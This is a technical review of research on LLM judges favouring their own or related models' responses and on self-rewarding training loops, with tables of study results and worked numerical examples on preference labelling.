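Roytburg and colleagues added that check when they repeated the experiments of four earlier studies, including the two just described. They also had the judge assess other models' responses in place of its own. When several other models had also given an inferior response to a prompt, they averaged the judge's votes across those responses.

On AlpacaEval's open-ended requests, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior responses 37.6% of the vote on average, and it gave equally inferior responses by other models 32.7%. Only the 4.9-point difference was self-preference.

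The next table compares Qwen judges of different sizes on AlpacaEval, all with Llama-3.1-70B as the rival. The middle column is the first column minus the last.

| Judge | Vote for its own inferior response | Vote for a stand-in | Self-preference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.8% | 32.5% | 3.3 |
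| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |

The smallest judges choose almost at random, so they pick the worse response about half the time, whichever model wrote it. The largest judge makes far fewer mistakes, but it picks the worse response more than twice as often when it wrote that response itself as when another model did.

A different team had earlier analysed the same responses and found the opposite trend. Their paper, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), compared the win rate each judge gave itself with the win rate three outside models gave it. By that measure, the 0.5-billion-parameter model had a bias of 41.7 points and the 14-billion-parameter model had one of 2.1. A judge that picks at random gives itself a win rate of about 50% however bad its answers are, so this measure counts an inability to judge as self-preference.

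### What the 89.6% figure means

Roytburg's paper describes its most quoted number, 89.6%, in two ways. In the abstract, it appears to be the share of all self-preference found in the cases that stayed statistically significant. The introduction gives it as the share of apparent self-preference that the judges' uncertainty explains.

The results support the introduction. The researchers list how much the control reduced the judge's apparent self-preference in each of 54 experiments. The average reduction is 89.6% across 50 of them, excluding four in which GPT models judged news summaries. The paper's conclusion reports the remaining 10.4% as the share of the bias that exceeds the control.

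Some reductions are larger than 100% because the judge favoured the stand-ins over its own answers. Capping these at 100% would lower the average to about 85%, which is still most of the effect.

About half of the experiments still showed a significant bias, which the average hides. On MMLU, Llama-3.3-70B's figure fell from 65.4% to 23.3 points, and on AlpacaEval, Gemma-2-9B's fell from 43.5% to 22.9 points. With the news summaries, however, the GPT judges favoured the stand-ins over their own work by 18 to 23 points. This is poor evidence that GPT-4 was biased against its own summaries, because some of the stand-ins came from newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3, and may have been better written even when they lost to the rival. But the result does remove most of the support that the original experiment gave to self-preference.

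The control can still count a judge's mistaken belief as self-preference. A judge that believes the tickets cost £24, for example, will prefer its own £24 to a stand-in's £54. Roytburg and colleagues therefore reran the analysis on the tests with known answers, using only stand-ins that reached the same wrong answer as the judge. The three judges with the largest bias still favoured their own version by 8 to 13 points. They must have been responding to something other than the final answer, perhaps the wording or the steps leading to it.

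### Some judges mark themselves down

Newer models aren't all biased in the same direction. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models on pairs of equally good responses to 100 AlpacaEval prompts. Two outside models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every response from 0 to 10, and a pair counted as equally good if the two average scores were within 0.25 of each other. The researchers then measured how often a judge picked its own response in both presentation orders, and subtracted the rate at which it picked a given response when it had written neither.

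Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own response 74% of the time, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own 19% of the time, against a baseline of 42%.

The baseline probably doesn't remove general preferences for length or style, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. A judge that likes lists and writes more of them than other models would still favour itself in the first comparison, while in the baseline its preference would help some authors as much as it hurt others. For someone labelling data, though, the result is the same whether the judge favours its answers because they are its own or because of their style.

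### Telling the judge who wrote an answer

Attaching names to responses adds another problem. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues swapped the name labels on summaries, and on one of their two datasets the GPT judges changed their preferences to follow the labels. Chae and colleagues tested this more carefully with ten recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

To rule out writing style as an explanation, the researchers had ten models each choose 20 ingredients for a story from a list of 200 prewritten sentences. Each model did this 30 times. The models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, such as originality. Seven of the ten rated their own selections higher on average. This advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the harshness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave more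 than four-fifths of their ratings as one of two adjacent scores.

Next they told the judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", whether or not this was true. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its rating by 0.43 points on average, while the real author made no detectable difference. Compared with their unlabelled ratings, six judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed only the increase, and GPT-5.5 showed only the decrease.

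A follow-up with 90 research proposals found a smaller effect, 0.20 points on a ten-point scale. But judges rated proposals labelled as their own slightly lower on feasibility.

Chae and colleagues doubt that familiarity explains much of self-preference, because the preference vanished in the unlabelled test. Each model had a recognisable pattern of choices, so its own selections should have been the most familiar to it. But all the models chose from the same sentences, so their selections lacked the word choices that make a model's own text probable to it. The experiment shows that a label can bias a judge, but it is a weak test of self-preference in ordinary prose.

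Hiding the author helps much less with ordinary prose. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (November 2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than a panel of outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the difference. This comparison has no stand-ins, so it doesn't separate bias from honest differences of opinion, but the cause was mostly in the text of the answers.

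### Relatives, and students of relatives

If something in the text causes this preference, a judge should also be lenient towards models that write like it. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as judges. They were somewhat less likely to call a response unacceptable when it came from a model in their own family, even after allowing for how strict each judge was and how often each model failed. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found a similar pattern in judges that handle images. In nine of the 12 pairings between different Qwen-based models, the judge favoured the related model.

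Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested whether a judge also favours a student model trained on the judge's answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge the students against one another on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. They repeated the experiment with Qwen-2.5-14B as the student.

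Call two teachers A and B. Let $w_{A,B}$ be the win rate that judge B gives to A's student, and let $\bar w_A$ be the average of the win rates that the two judges give to A's student. The leakage score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w_{A,A}-\bar w_A}{\bar w_A}+\frac{w_{B,B}-\bar w_B}{\bar w_B}\right)$$

Suppose GPT-4o judges its student to win 60% of comparisons and Gemini puts the figure for that student at 40%. The average is 50%, and each judge's figure for its own student is a fifth above the average, so the score is 20%. When the students are evenly matched, as here, the score equals the gap in percentage points between the two judges.

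For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. For Llama and Gemini, it was 16.4% and 21.9%. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero with both sets of students. Every high score involves Gemini, so leakage may be less general than the paper's title suggests, though the formula can't show which judge in a pair is responsible.

The score also depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data. These figures are all for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair with Mistral students.

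| Relation of the data's author to the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5) | 2.8% |

The second row means that the judge's taste survived two rounds of imitation with almost no loss.

For preference data, the most relevant result is DPO's score of only 5.2%. Li and colleagues attribute this to the training method, but the teachers also had a different role in that experiment. The students first learned from human-written examples, and the teachers then only picked the better of two sampled responses. Labels may carry less of a judge's style into the policy than full answers do, whatever the training method.

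Even a score of 5.2% is a reason not to evaluate a policy with the judge that labelled its training data, because that judge will rate the policy slightly higher than other judges would.

When the researchers asked the teachers to pick out their own students' responses, they mostly did no better than chance. A small classifier trained for the purpose could tell the three students apart 82% of the time. So the students had distinct styles, and the judges favoured the related style without being able to identify its source. This fits the probable-text explanation better than the recognition one.

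### Reward models built on the author's base model

A reward model that outputs only a score can still have a self-preference bias, even though it can't name an answer's author or follow an instruction to judge fairly. Developers build it from a language model, and its scores may still reflect how likely that language model found the text. Whether this happened was the open question about Nemotron-4 340B, whose reward model and policy shared a base model.

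Few researchers have measured this directly. Malik and colleagues did so in an appendix to RewardBench 2, and knew of no earlier analysis. They measured how highly reward models built on Llama, Qwen and Tülu models ranked responses from each of those models. Reward models ranked their own base model's responses slightly higher than other reward models did. The difference was statistically significant and remained when the researchers separated the reward models by training data.

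The training data mattered as well. Reward models trained on Tülu's preference data favoured Tülu's responses more than those trained on Skywork's data did. Since the Tülu data includes responses written by a Tülu model, a reward model can pick up the preference from its examples even if its base model is unrelated. (*CHARM* (2025) found that judges which reason in words also favour particular models' responses.)

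There is stronger evidence that the base model influences a reward model's scores. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models trained on different base models with identical data and settings. It found consistent differences between the values that Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models favoured, and traced them to the probabilities that the base models assigned to words. These preferences concern content rather than authorship, but they could still lead a reward model to favour answers from related models, since a model also writes according to those probabilities.

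None of this evidence measures self-preference in Nemotron-4. The effect on its labels is probably small, because adding the same amount to both scores in a pair doesn't change their order. The same reasoning applies to many pipelines. Suppose the reward model adds 0.3 to anything a Nemotron model wrote. If both responses come from Nemotron models, the order stays the same. If one comes from Mixtral and deserves 5.6, a Nemotron response that deserves 5.4 would score 5.7 and wrongly win.

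NVIDIA took its responses mostly from intermediate Nemotron models, so most of such a bonus would cancel out. It wouldn't cancel in the filter that required the chosen response to be good in itself, where a fixed bonus has the same effect as a lower pass mark. Some intermediate models may also have written more like the base model than others. On-policy pairs give the same protection, though the judge may still favour whichever response is more typical of the policy.

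### Choosing a judge from another family

The simplest remedy is to use an unrelated judge. The leakage results support this, since the score fell from 23.6% to 2.8% as the models became less closely related, even within one family. But it is hard to establish that a judge is unrelated, because developers rarely disclose which models wrote their training data, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work showing that judges also favour models that behave like them.

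Using an unrelated judge also doesn't help if it is much weaker. In the Qwen results, the 32-billion-parameter judge preferred its own inferior response 22% of the time. The 3-billion-parameter judge preferred other models' inferior responses 44% of the time, where self-preference was not a factor. A developer choosing between these two would get better labels from the larger judge, despite its bias.

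### Disguising the author

Leaving out names has no drawback, and the label experiments are a good reason to do it. A developer can remove the remaining clues by having another model rewrite both responses in one style before the judge sees them. *Beyond the Surface* tried this using DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite the responses. The apparent bias of the Llama-3.1-8B base model fell from 18.7 points to 7.2, and that of the 70-billion-parameter version fell from 3.3 to 1.4.

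Li and colleagues had mixed results from rewriting the students' responses. Removing stylistic habits roughly halved the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini, from 17.5% to 9.0%, but barely changed the score for GPT-4o and Llama, which was already low. In a separate test, GPT-4 judged responses by its own students on pairs that people had labelled, and the researchers measured how much more often its mistakes favoured the students than their opponents. That difference rose slightly after paraphrasing, from 17.8 to 18.7 points.

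Rewriting responses is awkward for preference data because the policy should learn style as well as content. A developer could show the judge the rewritten copies and keep the originals in the triplet. But the label would then reflect only content, so a clumsily written response could beat a clear one.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Chen and colleagues found that judges picked their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before giving a verdict. Models trained to reason at length made this mistake least often. Roytburg and colleagues tested step-by-step reasoning again with their control and found "limited evidence" that it helps. The table gives self-preference in points, first without reasoning and then with it.

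| Judge | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.7 → −7.3 | 0.3 → −12.2 | 1.0 → 0.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.8 → 4.4 | 23.3 → 9.7 | 9.0 → 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.4 → 18.9 | 10.3 → −4.8 | 6.6 → 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −2.8 → 18.4 | 12.9 → 10.3 | 6.9 → 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.4 → 8.3 | 17.1 → 10.3 | 0.5 → 2.3 |

These numbers are more favourable to reasoning than the paper's discussion suggests. The figure fell in 11 of the 15 comparisons, including all five on MMLU. Three of the four rises were on MATH500, and the starting figures for the two largest were based on fewer than 30 problems each. The rise on MMLU that the paper mentions appears only in the uncorrected figures, where four of the five judges picked their own wrong answers more often after reasoning.

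So the two teams disagree less about self-preference than about whether reasoning makes these judges more accurate. Roytburg and colleagues also didn't test the long-reasoning models that had the best results in the earlier study. *Beyond the Surface* did test two such models, without stand-ins. One overrated itself by 4.8 points and the other by 0.6, compared with 2.6 for Qwen2.5-32B, the ordinary model they were built on. Reasoning is worth trying when a judge has to label problems that it might get wrong itself, but a developer should measure the effect on the specific judge.

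### Other repairs to a single verdict

Warning a judge about this bias does little to reduce it. In *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a reminder about self-preference corrected none of a Llama-3.1-8B judge's biased verdicts on news summaries. In the preference leakage tests, a prompt slightly increased GPT-4's bias, from 17.8 to 18.3 points.

Yang and colleagues had the judge compare two responses separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority of the five verdicts. Among the models with a strong bias in either direction, this reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. The original procedure scored each response on its own, so some of the improvement may come from comparing the responses side by side. Detailed criteria don't remove the bias completely. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* cites work in which self-preference persisted even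 when the criteria were fully objective.

Measuring the bias and subtracting it worked better. Li and colleagues used a held-out set of examples to adjust GPT-4's verdicts, which cut its bias towards its student models from 17.8 points to 7.3. The developer has to know which model wrote each response, which is usually easy when building a dataset. The adjustment may not carry over to other kinds of prompt.

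Barzdukas and colleagues also tried changing the judge. Fine-tuning it with DPO corrected 49% of its biased verdicts and reversed about 10% of its correct ones. Steering, which adds a fixed vector to the judge's internal activations, corrected 97% of the biased verdicts, but it also reversed between 47% and 93% of the verdicts in which the judge had rightly preferred its own summary. A judge that rejects its own work regardless of quality has the opposite bias, and would add different errors to the labels.

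## Training a model over several rounds on labels it gave itself

In a self-rewarding loop, a model answers a set of prompts, scores its own answers, pairs high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones and trains on the pairs. The trained model then becomes the judge for the next round, so labelling mistakes can grow from round to round, whereas they don't change when a judge labels a stored dataset once.

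### The loop in Self-Rewarding Language Models

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University built the best-known version, starting from Llama 2 70B. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. A model wrote the judging examples, but the researchers kept only those whose scores matched the human ranking of the answers. The judge therefore started with human guidance, but nobody labelled any pairs after that.

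Each round had five steps:

1. A separate, fixed Llama 2 chat model wrote new prompts.
2. The current model wrote four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scored every answer out of 5, three times over, and the researchers averaged the scores.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair, unless their scores were equal.
5. DPO trained the model on these pairs, and the new model wrote and judged the answers in the next round.

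Under the scoring prompt, the judge added up points for each answer. An answer earned one point for relevant information, another for covering much of the question and a third for answering its basic elements usefully. The fourth was for a clear, well-organised answer in the voice of an AI assistant, and the fifth for an expert answer with nothing superfluous. The judge wrote a short justification before giving the total. Before any training on judging examples, the model agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs with this prompt, but on only 26.6% with a prompt that had it choose from five described quality levels.

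None of the five points explicitly requires the answer to be correct. A clear, confident answer of £24 to the railcard problem could score well if the judge didn't detect the mistake.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Judge's agreement with human rankings | Answer length (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1.0 |
| After one round (3,964 pairs) | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1.4 |
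| After two rounds (6,942 more pairs) | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2.3 |

The win rate doubled, and the researchers' own blind comparisons on 50 prompts also favoured the later models. But these win rates aren't corrected for answer length, which more than doubled. The judge also improved, but mostly before the loop began. The human-ranked examples had raised its agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%, and the two rounds of self-labelling added only 3 points.

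The gains didn't extend to maths, where accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes poor results in maths as a general weakness of these methods, and has the model judge individual steps of a solution instead.

### A judge that misses the author's mistakes

The danger in this loop is that the model may repeat its mistakes when it scores its own answers. If it calculates the price of a £72 ticket with a third off as a third of the fare, it may write £24 and then score £24 above the correct answer, £48. Self-preference can't change the labels, because the model wrote all four candidates.

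*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) measured how often a judge model accepts another model's wrong answers. OpenAI models checked maths solutions by Qwen2.5 models without seeing the stored answers. On GSM8K, GPT-4o mini accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a 0.5-billion-parameter model and 55% of those from a 14-billion-parameter one. The larger model made fewer mistakes, but they were harder to spot. On harder problems, GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of a 7-billion-parameter model's wrong answers, while two stronger judges accepted 5% and 9%.

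A self-rewarding model would therefore have to improve at judging answers at least as fast as it improves at writing them. Its blind spot may also be larger than these figures, since it has the same gaps in knowledge when it writes and when it judges, but Rajput and colleagues used separate models and didn't test this. A model may also miss errors that it has the knowledge to correct. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites work in which models corrected an error in a user's text but missed the same error in their own earlier output.

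Rajput and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model over several rounds on a stronger model's corrections to the answers the judge had rejected. The judge rated about 3% of the answers delivered to users as wrong in every round, but 14% to 32% were wrong when checked against the stored answers. The training was damaging the model, and the judge's figures didn't show it. This was a single run of supervised fine-tuning rather than DPO, but the same warning applies to any loop that measures its progress with its own judge, so a developer needs a separate set of prompts with known answers.

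### A small error over two rounds

Suppose a policy misreads the discount in 20% of its answers to problems like the railcard one. We sample two answers to each problem, and a judge picks one.

Judge A shares the misreading slightly. When only one answer contains the mistake, the judge picks that answer 60% of the time. It is right on 90% of the other pairs, where the answers differ only in clarity. Judge B has no consistent bias but is right on only 60% of both kinds of pair.

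If DPO reaches its optimum with β = 1, it multiplies the odds of the mistake by the odds that the judge prefers the mistaken answer. With judge A, the odds go from 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.6/0.4 = 0.375, a rate of 27%. The new model makes the mistake more often and is the next judge, so suppose it picks the mistaken answer 65% of the time.

| | Judge A (consistent error) | Judge B (random errors) |
|---|---|---|
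| Correct labels, round 1 | 74% | 60% |
| Answers with the mistake after round 1 | 27% | 14% |
| Correct labels, round 2 | 68% | 60% |
| Answers with the mistake after round 2 | 41% | 10% |

Judge A labels more accurately than judge B in both rounds, yet training on its labels makes the mistake twice as common. Judge B gets 40% of its labels wrong, but the mistake becomes half as common because those errors don't favour the misreading. Even if judge A's bias stayed at 60%, the mistake rate would reach 36%. The usual β of 0.1 allows much larger changes, though real training stops well short of the optimum.

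### Early gains, then collapse

Later experiments, mostly with smaller models, ran for more rounds. In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 on prompts from five reasoning and knowledge tests, then measured its accuracy on the tests' held-out questions. Their plain loop used the model's implicit reward from DPO as the judge. The last column shows their own method, CREAM.

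| Self-labelled rounds | Plain loop, average | Plain loop, GSM8K | CREAM, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2% | 78.4% | 80.2% |
| 1 | 81.0% | 78.0% | 81.7% |
| 2 | 80.7% | 77.5% | 83.4% |
| 3 | 79.3% | 75.8% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 75.6% | 64.2% | 83.1% |
| 5 | 68.6% | 59.3% | 82.7% |

The plain loop gained less than a point in one round and had lost almost 12 points by the fifth. The weaker Llama-2's average fell from 49.4% to 48.0% after one round and to 40.1% after two.

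The judge can also get worse as it labels. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) followed a length-controlled self-rewarding loop with Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four rounds. The judge's agreement with people, counting ties, started at 62.8%, rose to 64.1% in the second round and fell to 60.2% in the third.

The pairs also become less informative. As a policy improves, its worst answers usually improve along with its best, so the scores of the chosen and rejected answers move closer together. On a five-point scale, more pairs tie and drop out. The remaining labels depend on smaller differences, where the judge is least reliable.

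A loss of variety has a similar effect. In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026), self-training without any check doubled a measure of repetition across outputs, from 0.32 to 0.64. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) ran a related four-round loop in which a model learned to absorb new information but didn't judge itself. In one setting, accuracy rose from 27.3% to 35.1% in the second round, then fell to 6.7% in the third. In another, accuracy hardly changed, but the number of distinct outputs per 100 fell from 82 to 5 between the second and fourth rounds.

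The number of useful rounds therefore varies. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters usually peaked after one round of plain self-labelling, while the 70-billion-parameter model was still improving after two, when Yuan and colleagues stopped. None of these experiments used a model close to today's best. Those models are much better judges and might keep improving for more rounds, but their mistakes might also be harder to catch.

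### When a model's verdict and its implicit reward disagree

A developer can have a DPO-trained model judge a pair of responses in two ways, by prompting it for a verdict in words or by calculating which response has the higher implicit reward. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, compared the two methods in Mistral-7B during a plain self-rewarding loop. The two methods disagreed on between 48% and 53% of pairs in every round.

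The spoken verdicts and the implicit reward disagreed about as often as two coin tosses would. The spoken verdicts may have been little better than guesses, since they were right on only about half of the RewardBench pairs that received a valid label. A judge that guesses at random disagrees with any other judge half the time, however good the other one is, so we can't tell from the disagreement rate alone whether the implicit reward was any good.

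Zhou and colleagues' method, SCIR (self-consistent internal rewards), trains the two judges to agree. The model judges each pair under two prompts, with the responses in both orders, and the method averages the four results. If either judge is more than 70% confident, an extra loss moves the other towards it. DPO then trains on the pair only if both judges prefer the same response. The model relabels pairs at every training step, so the labels don't go out of date during a round.

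The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after three rounds. The models started at about 10% to 11% and 22% to 24%.

| Source of labels | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken verdicts | 10.7% | 24.0% |
| Implicit reward | 14.2% | – |
| External Skywork reward model | 15.9% | – |
| SCIR | 24.9% | 35.0% |

Training on the model's stated verdicts seemed to work well for the Instruct model, whose uncorrected win rate rose from 16.1% to 28.4%. But its answers also became 85% longer, and its length-controlled win rate peaked at 26.7% after the first round. With SCIR, answers grew longer too, though in the Instruct model by less than with stated verdicts, and the length-controlled win rates still rose.

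Both parts of the method helped. When the researchers left out the agreement loss in Mistral-7B's third round, the win rate was 22.7% instead of 24.9%. Without the DPO step on agreed pairs, it was 22.4%. SCIR didn't improve mathematical accuracy. Mistral-7B scored 36.6% on GSM8K before the three rounds and 36.5% after.

### Weighting labels by agreement with the previous model

CREAM compares the current model with its predecessor instead. Both rank five responses to each prompt by implicit reward, and $C$ is the share of response pairs that they put in the same order, averaged over all prompts. The loss for each preference pair is then

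$$\mathcal{L} = C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_c, y_r) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_r, y_c)$$

The second term trains on the same pair with the label reversed. If the two models agree on 90% of the orderings, the loss treats each label as having a 10% chance of being wrong. This is conservative DPO with an error rate estimated from the models' agreement instead of set by hand. A version with a hand-set rate averaged 81.3% after two rounds, compared with 83.4% for CREAM.

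Wang and colleagues' algorithm uses one value of $C$ for the whole round, so a pair that the two models ranked in opposite orders gets the same weight as one they ranked the same way. Although they present the method as a way to learn less from doubtful pairs, its benefit may come from making every update more cautious.

CREAM delayed the peak to the third round and almost prevented the later collapse. It helped Llama-2 much less, raising the model's average from 49.4% to 50.5% in two rounds. Labels from an external reward model, supplemented by the tests' known answers, raised the same model's average to 59.4%.

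### Votes from the present and the past

*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea to train a judge rather than a model that answers questions. The judge compares two responses, A and B, eight times. The method averages the verdicts, counting each one for A as +1 and each one for B as −1, then adds the average of the labels the pair received earlier in training. The sign of the total gives the new label, and a total of zero means no label.

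Suppose the judge now votes five to three for A, an average of +0.25. If the pair's earlier labels were B, B and A, their average is −0.33. The two averages add up to −0.08, so the new label is B. Counting the earlier labels stops a brief shift in the votes from reversing a label, but also makes an early mistake harder to correct. Reinforcement learning then rewards verdicts that match the label, with a small bonus for those whose explanations resemble the others.

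ConsistRM raised Qwen3-8B's average score on five judging benchmarks from 70.9% to 73.5%. Training on human labels gave 72.5%, and training on majority votes without memory gave 71.7%. Without its memory, ConsistRM scored 70.4%, slightly below the untrained model. With ConsistRM, the accuracy of the labels the model gave itself rose from 80.3% to 91.5% over 320 training steps.

The method still used some human labels, which Liang and colleagues needed to remove every pair that the judge got right all eight times. This filter kept the pairs that the judge got wrong all eight times, which voting can't correct. About 9.5% of the labels were still wrong late in training. Removing those pairs and retraining changed the average score by only 0.2 points, so they seem to have done little harm to this judge. Liang and colleagues didn't use the judge to train a policy, where a consistent bias in those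 labels could matter more.

### Why consistency is not correctness

Agreement is evidence of accuracy only if the judges make different mistakes. Discarding the pairs they disagree on removes many independent errors but keeps the shared ones, as it does when one LLM judge labels each pair twice.

Successive versions of one model are likely to share many errors. CREAM's second- and third-generation models ranked 92% of response pairs the same way, but Wang and colleagues put ranking accuracy at no more than 70%. If both figures held for the same pairs, the two models were both wrong on at least 22% of them. SCIR has a related weakness because it trains two judges to agree, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that a label is correct. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment with the Instruct model, accuracy on the agreed pairs rose from round to round, but the loss does not guarantee this.

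The problem is clearer in a simpler loop that *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses, where the reward for a response is the log-probability that the model itself assigns to it. If β is 1 and training reaches its target, each round squares the probability of every response and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the only possible responses to the railcard problem are £48 and £24. The table shows the probability of the correct one.

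| Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69% | 84% |
| 40% | 31% | 16% |

Both models become more consistent, but only one becomes more accurate. The loop makes a model more likely to give the answer it already favors, which helps on questions where that answer is right. The majority-vote labels discussed earlier work for the same reason and fail in the same cases. Wang and colleagues prove that the training loss in their loop converges, but not that the labels are right.

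### Anchoring the loop with outside checks

A loop can correct a shared blind spot only with information that the model didn't produce. CREAM can get this information from an external reward model, whose ranking replaces the predecessor's in calculating $C$. This raised Llama-2's average after one round from 48.8% to 50.2%, but made almost no difference for Llama-3.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes using verifiable tasks to keep the judge accurate. For open-ended prompts such as creative writing, Kimi K2 writes several responses, and a critic version of the same model compares them in pairs. The critic follows written criteria, including some meant to prevent reward hacking and some that people wrote for particular kinds of prompt. Kimi K2 also answers maths, coding and other prompts that have a verifier, and the critic is continually trained on those responses and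 their verified results. The critic's comparisons are used as rewards during reinforcement learning rather than stored as triplets, but a developer could update a judge in the same way between rounds of DPO.

The design depends on accuracy transferring from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones. There is some reason to expect this for factual and logical errors, since a critic that learns to catch the railcard mistake may well catch a faulty calculation in a business plan. It is less clear why training on verified maths would correct a critic's preference for vague compost advice or flattery, since no verifier marks those wrong. Moonshot credits the method with broad improvements but gives no figures for how much the updates to the critic contributed.

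Another approach is to train a critic on verified results and then freeze it. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) does this with the critic from a PPO run, which had learned to predict whether a response would turn out correct. The frozen critic scored a random correct response above a random incorrect one 94% of the time on responses from early in that run, and 96% on responses from its end. This is encouraging, but the responses came from a policy that was rewarded by a verifier. A policy trained against the frozen critic would be rewarded for incorrect responses that the critic mistakenly scores highly.

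*Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) also uses a frozen critic for all of a policy's rewards. The critic judges ideas for machine-learning experiments, and the method takes the majority of 16 verdicts on each idea. A majority vote can't correct a mistake that the critic makes every time.

A safer method is to use the model's judge for advice and a verifier for the reward. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), a frozen judge comments on each attempt, the policy revises its answer, and only the correctness of the final answer earns a reward. Bad advice can waste an attempt, but it can't earn a reward for a wrong answer. The policy's accuracy on its first attempt, before any advice, rose by about 30% in relative terms after ordinary reinforcement learning had stopped improving it. This works only for prompts with a known answer. For other prompts, a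 developer can give the judge a reference response to compare against.

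## Judging against a reference answer when no automatic check exists

The compost prompt has no answer key, but a developer can get a good answer from an expert or a stronger model and show it to the judge. The judge can then compare the two responses with that answer instead of relying only on what it already knows. The label still isn't ground truth, because the judge decides which response is better.

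Suppose the reference answer advises beginners to leave meat out of the compost heap because it attracts rats. One response confidently recommends adding leftover chicken, while a plainer one gives sound advice. A weak judge might prefer the confident response, but it is more likely to catch the mistake if it can see the reference answer.

*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces RefEval, a prompt for judging responses against a reference answer. The prompt tells the judge that the reference is correct and asks it to check each response's facts against the reference, consider how closely the response matches it, and mark down content that goes beyond it.

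### Which judges gain from a reference

To test the prompt, the researchers had 11 open models compare pairs of responses from five datasets that people had already judged. GPT-4o wrote nearly all the references, and each judge saw every pair in both orders. Average accuracy was 72.3% with a standard prompt and 79.1% with RefEval. The researchers' own prompt without a reference scored 73.7%, so some of the gain came from better instructions. Instructions for using the reference also mattered, since adding references to two older prompts raised accuracy by only about 2 points.

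| Judge | Standard prompt | New prompt, no reference | RefEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 47.0% | 61.2% | 69.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 60.1% | 72.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.0% | 71.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.5% | 83.3% | 82.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.4% | 83.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.2% | 85.6% | 85.9% |

Weak judges gained the most. Llama-3-8B improved by 17.4 points, although 12.2 of those came from the new prompt alone. Llama-3.1-70B gained less than a point, and Qwen2.5-14B did slightly worse with a reference than without one.

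GPT-4o also gained less than a point when it judged with references it had written itself. On a set of adversarial pairs, its accuracy rose from 86.8% to 88.4% after a person improved some of the references. But Shi and colleagues edited only 23 references, all for pairs that GPT-4o had judged wrongly, so the edits were unlikely to lower its accuracy. GPT-4.1's similar gain, from 86.7% to 88.6%, is somewhat better evidence that improving references helps.

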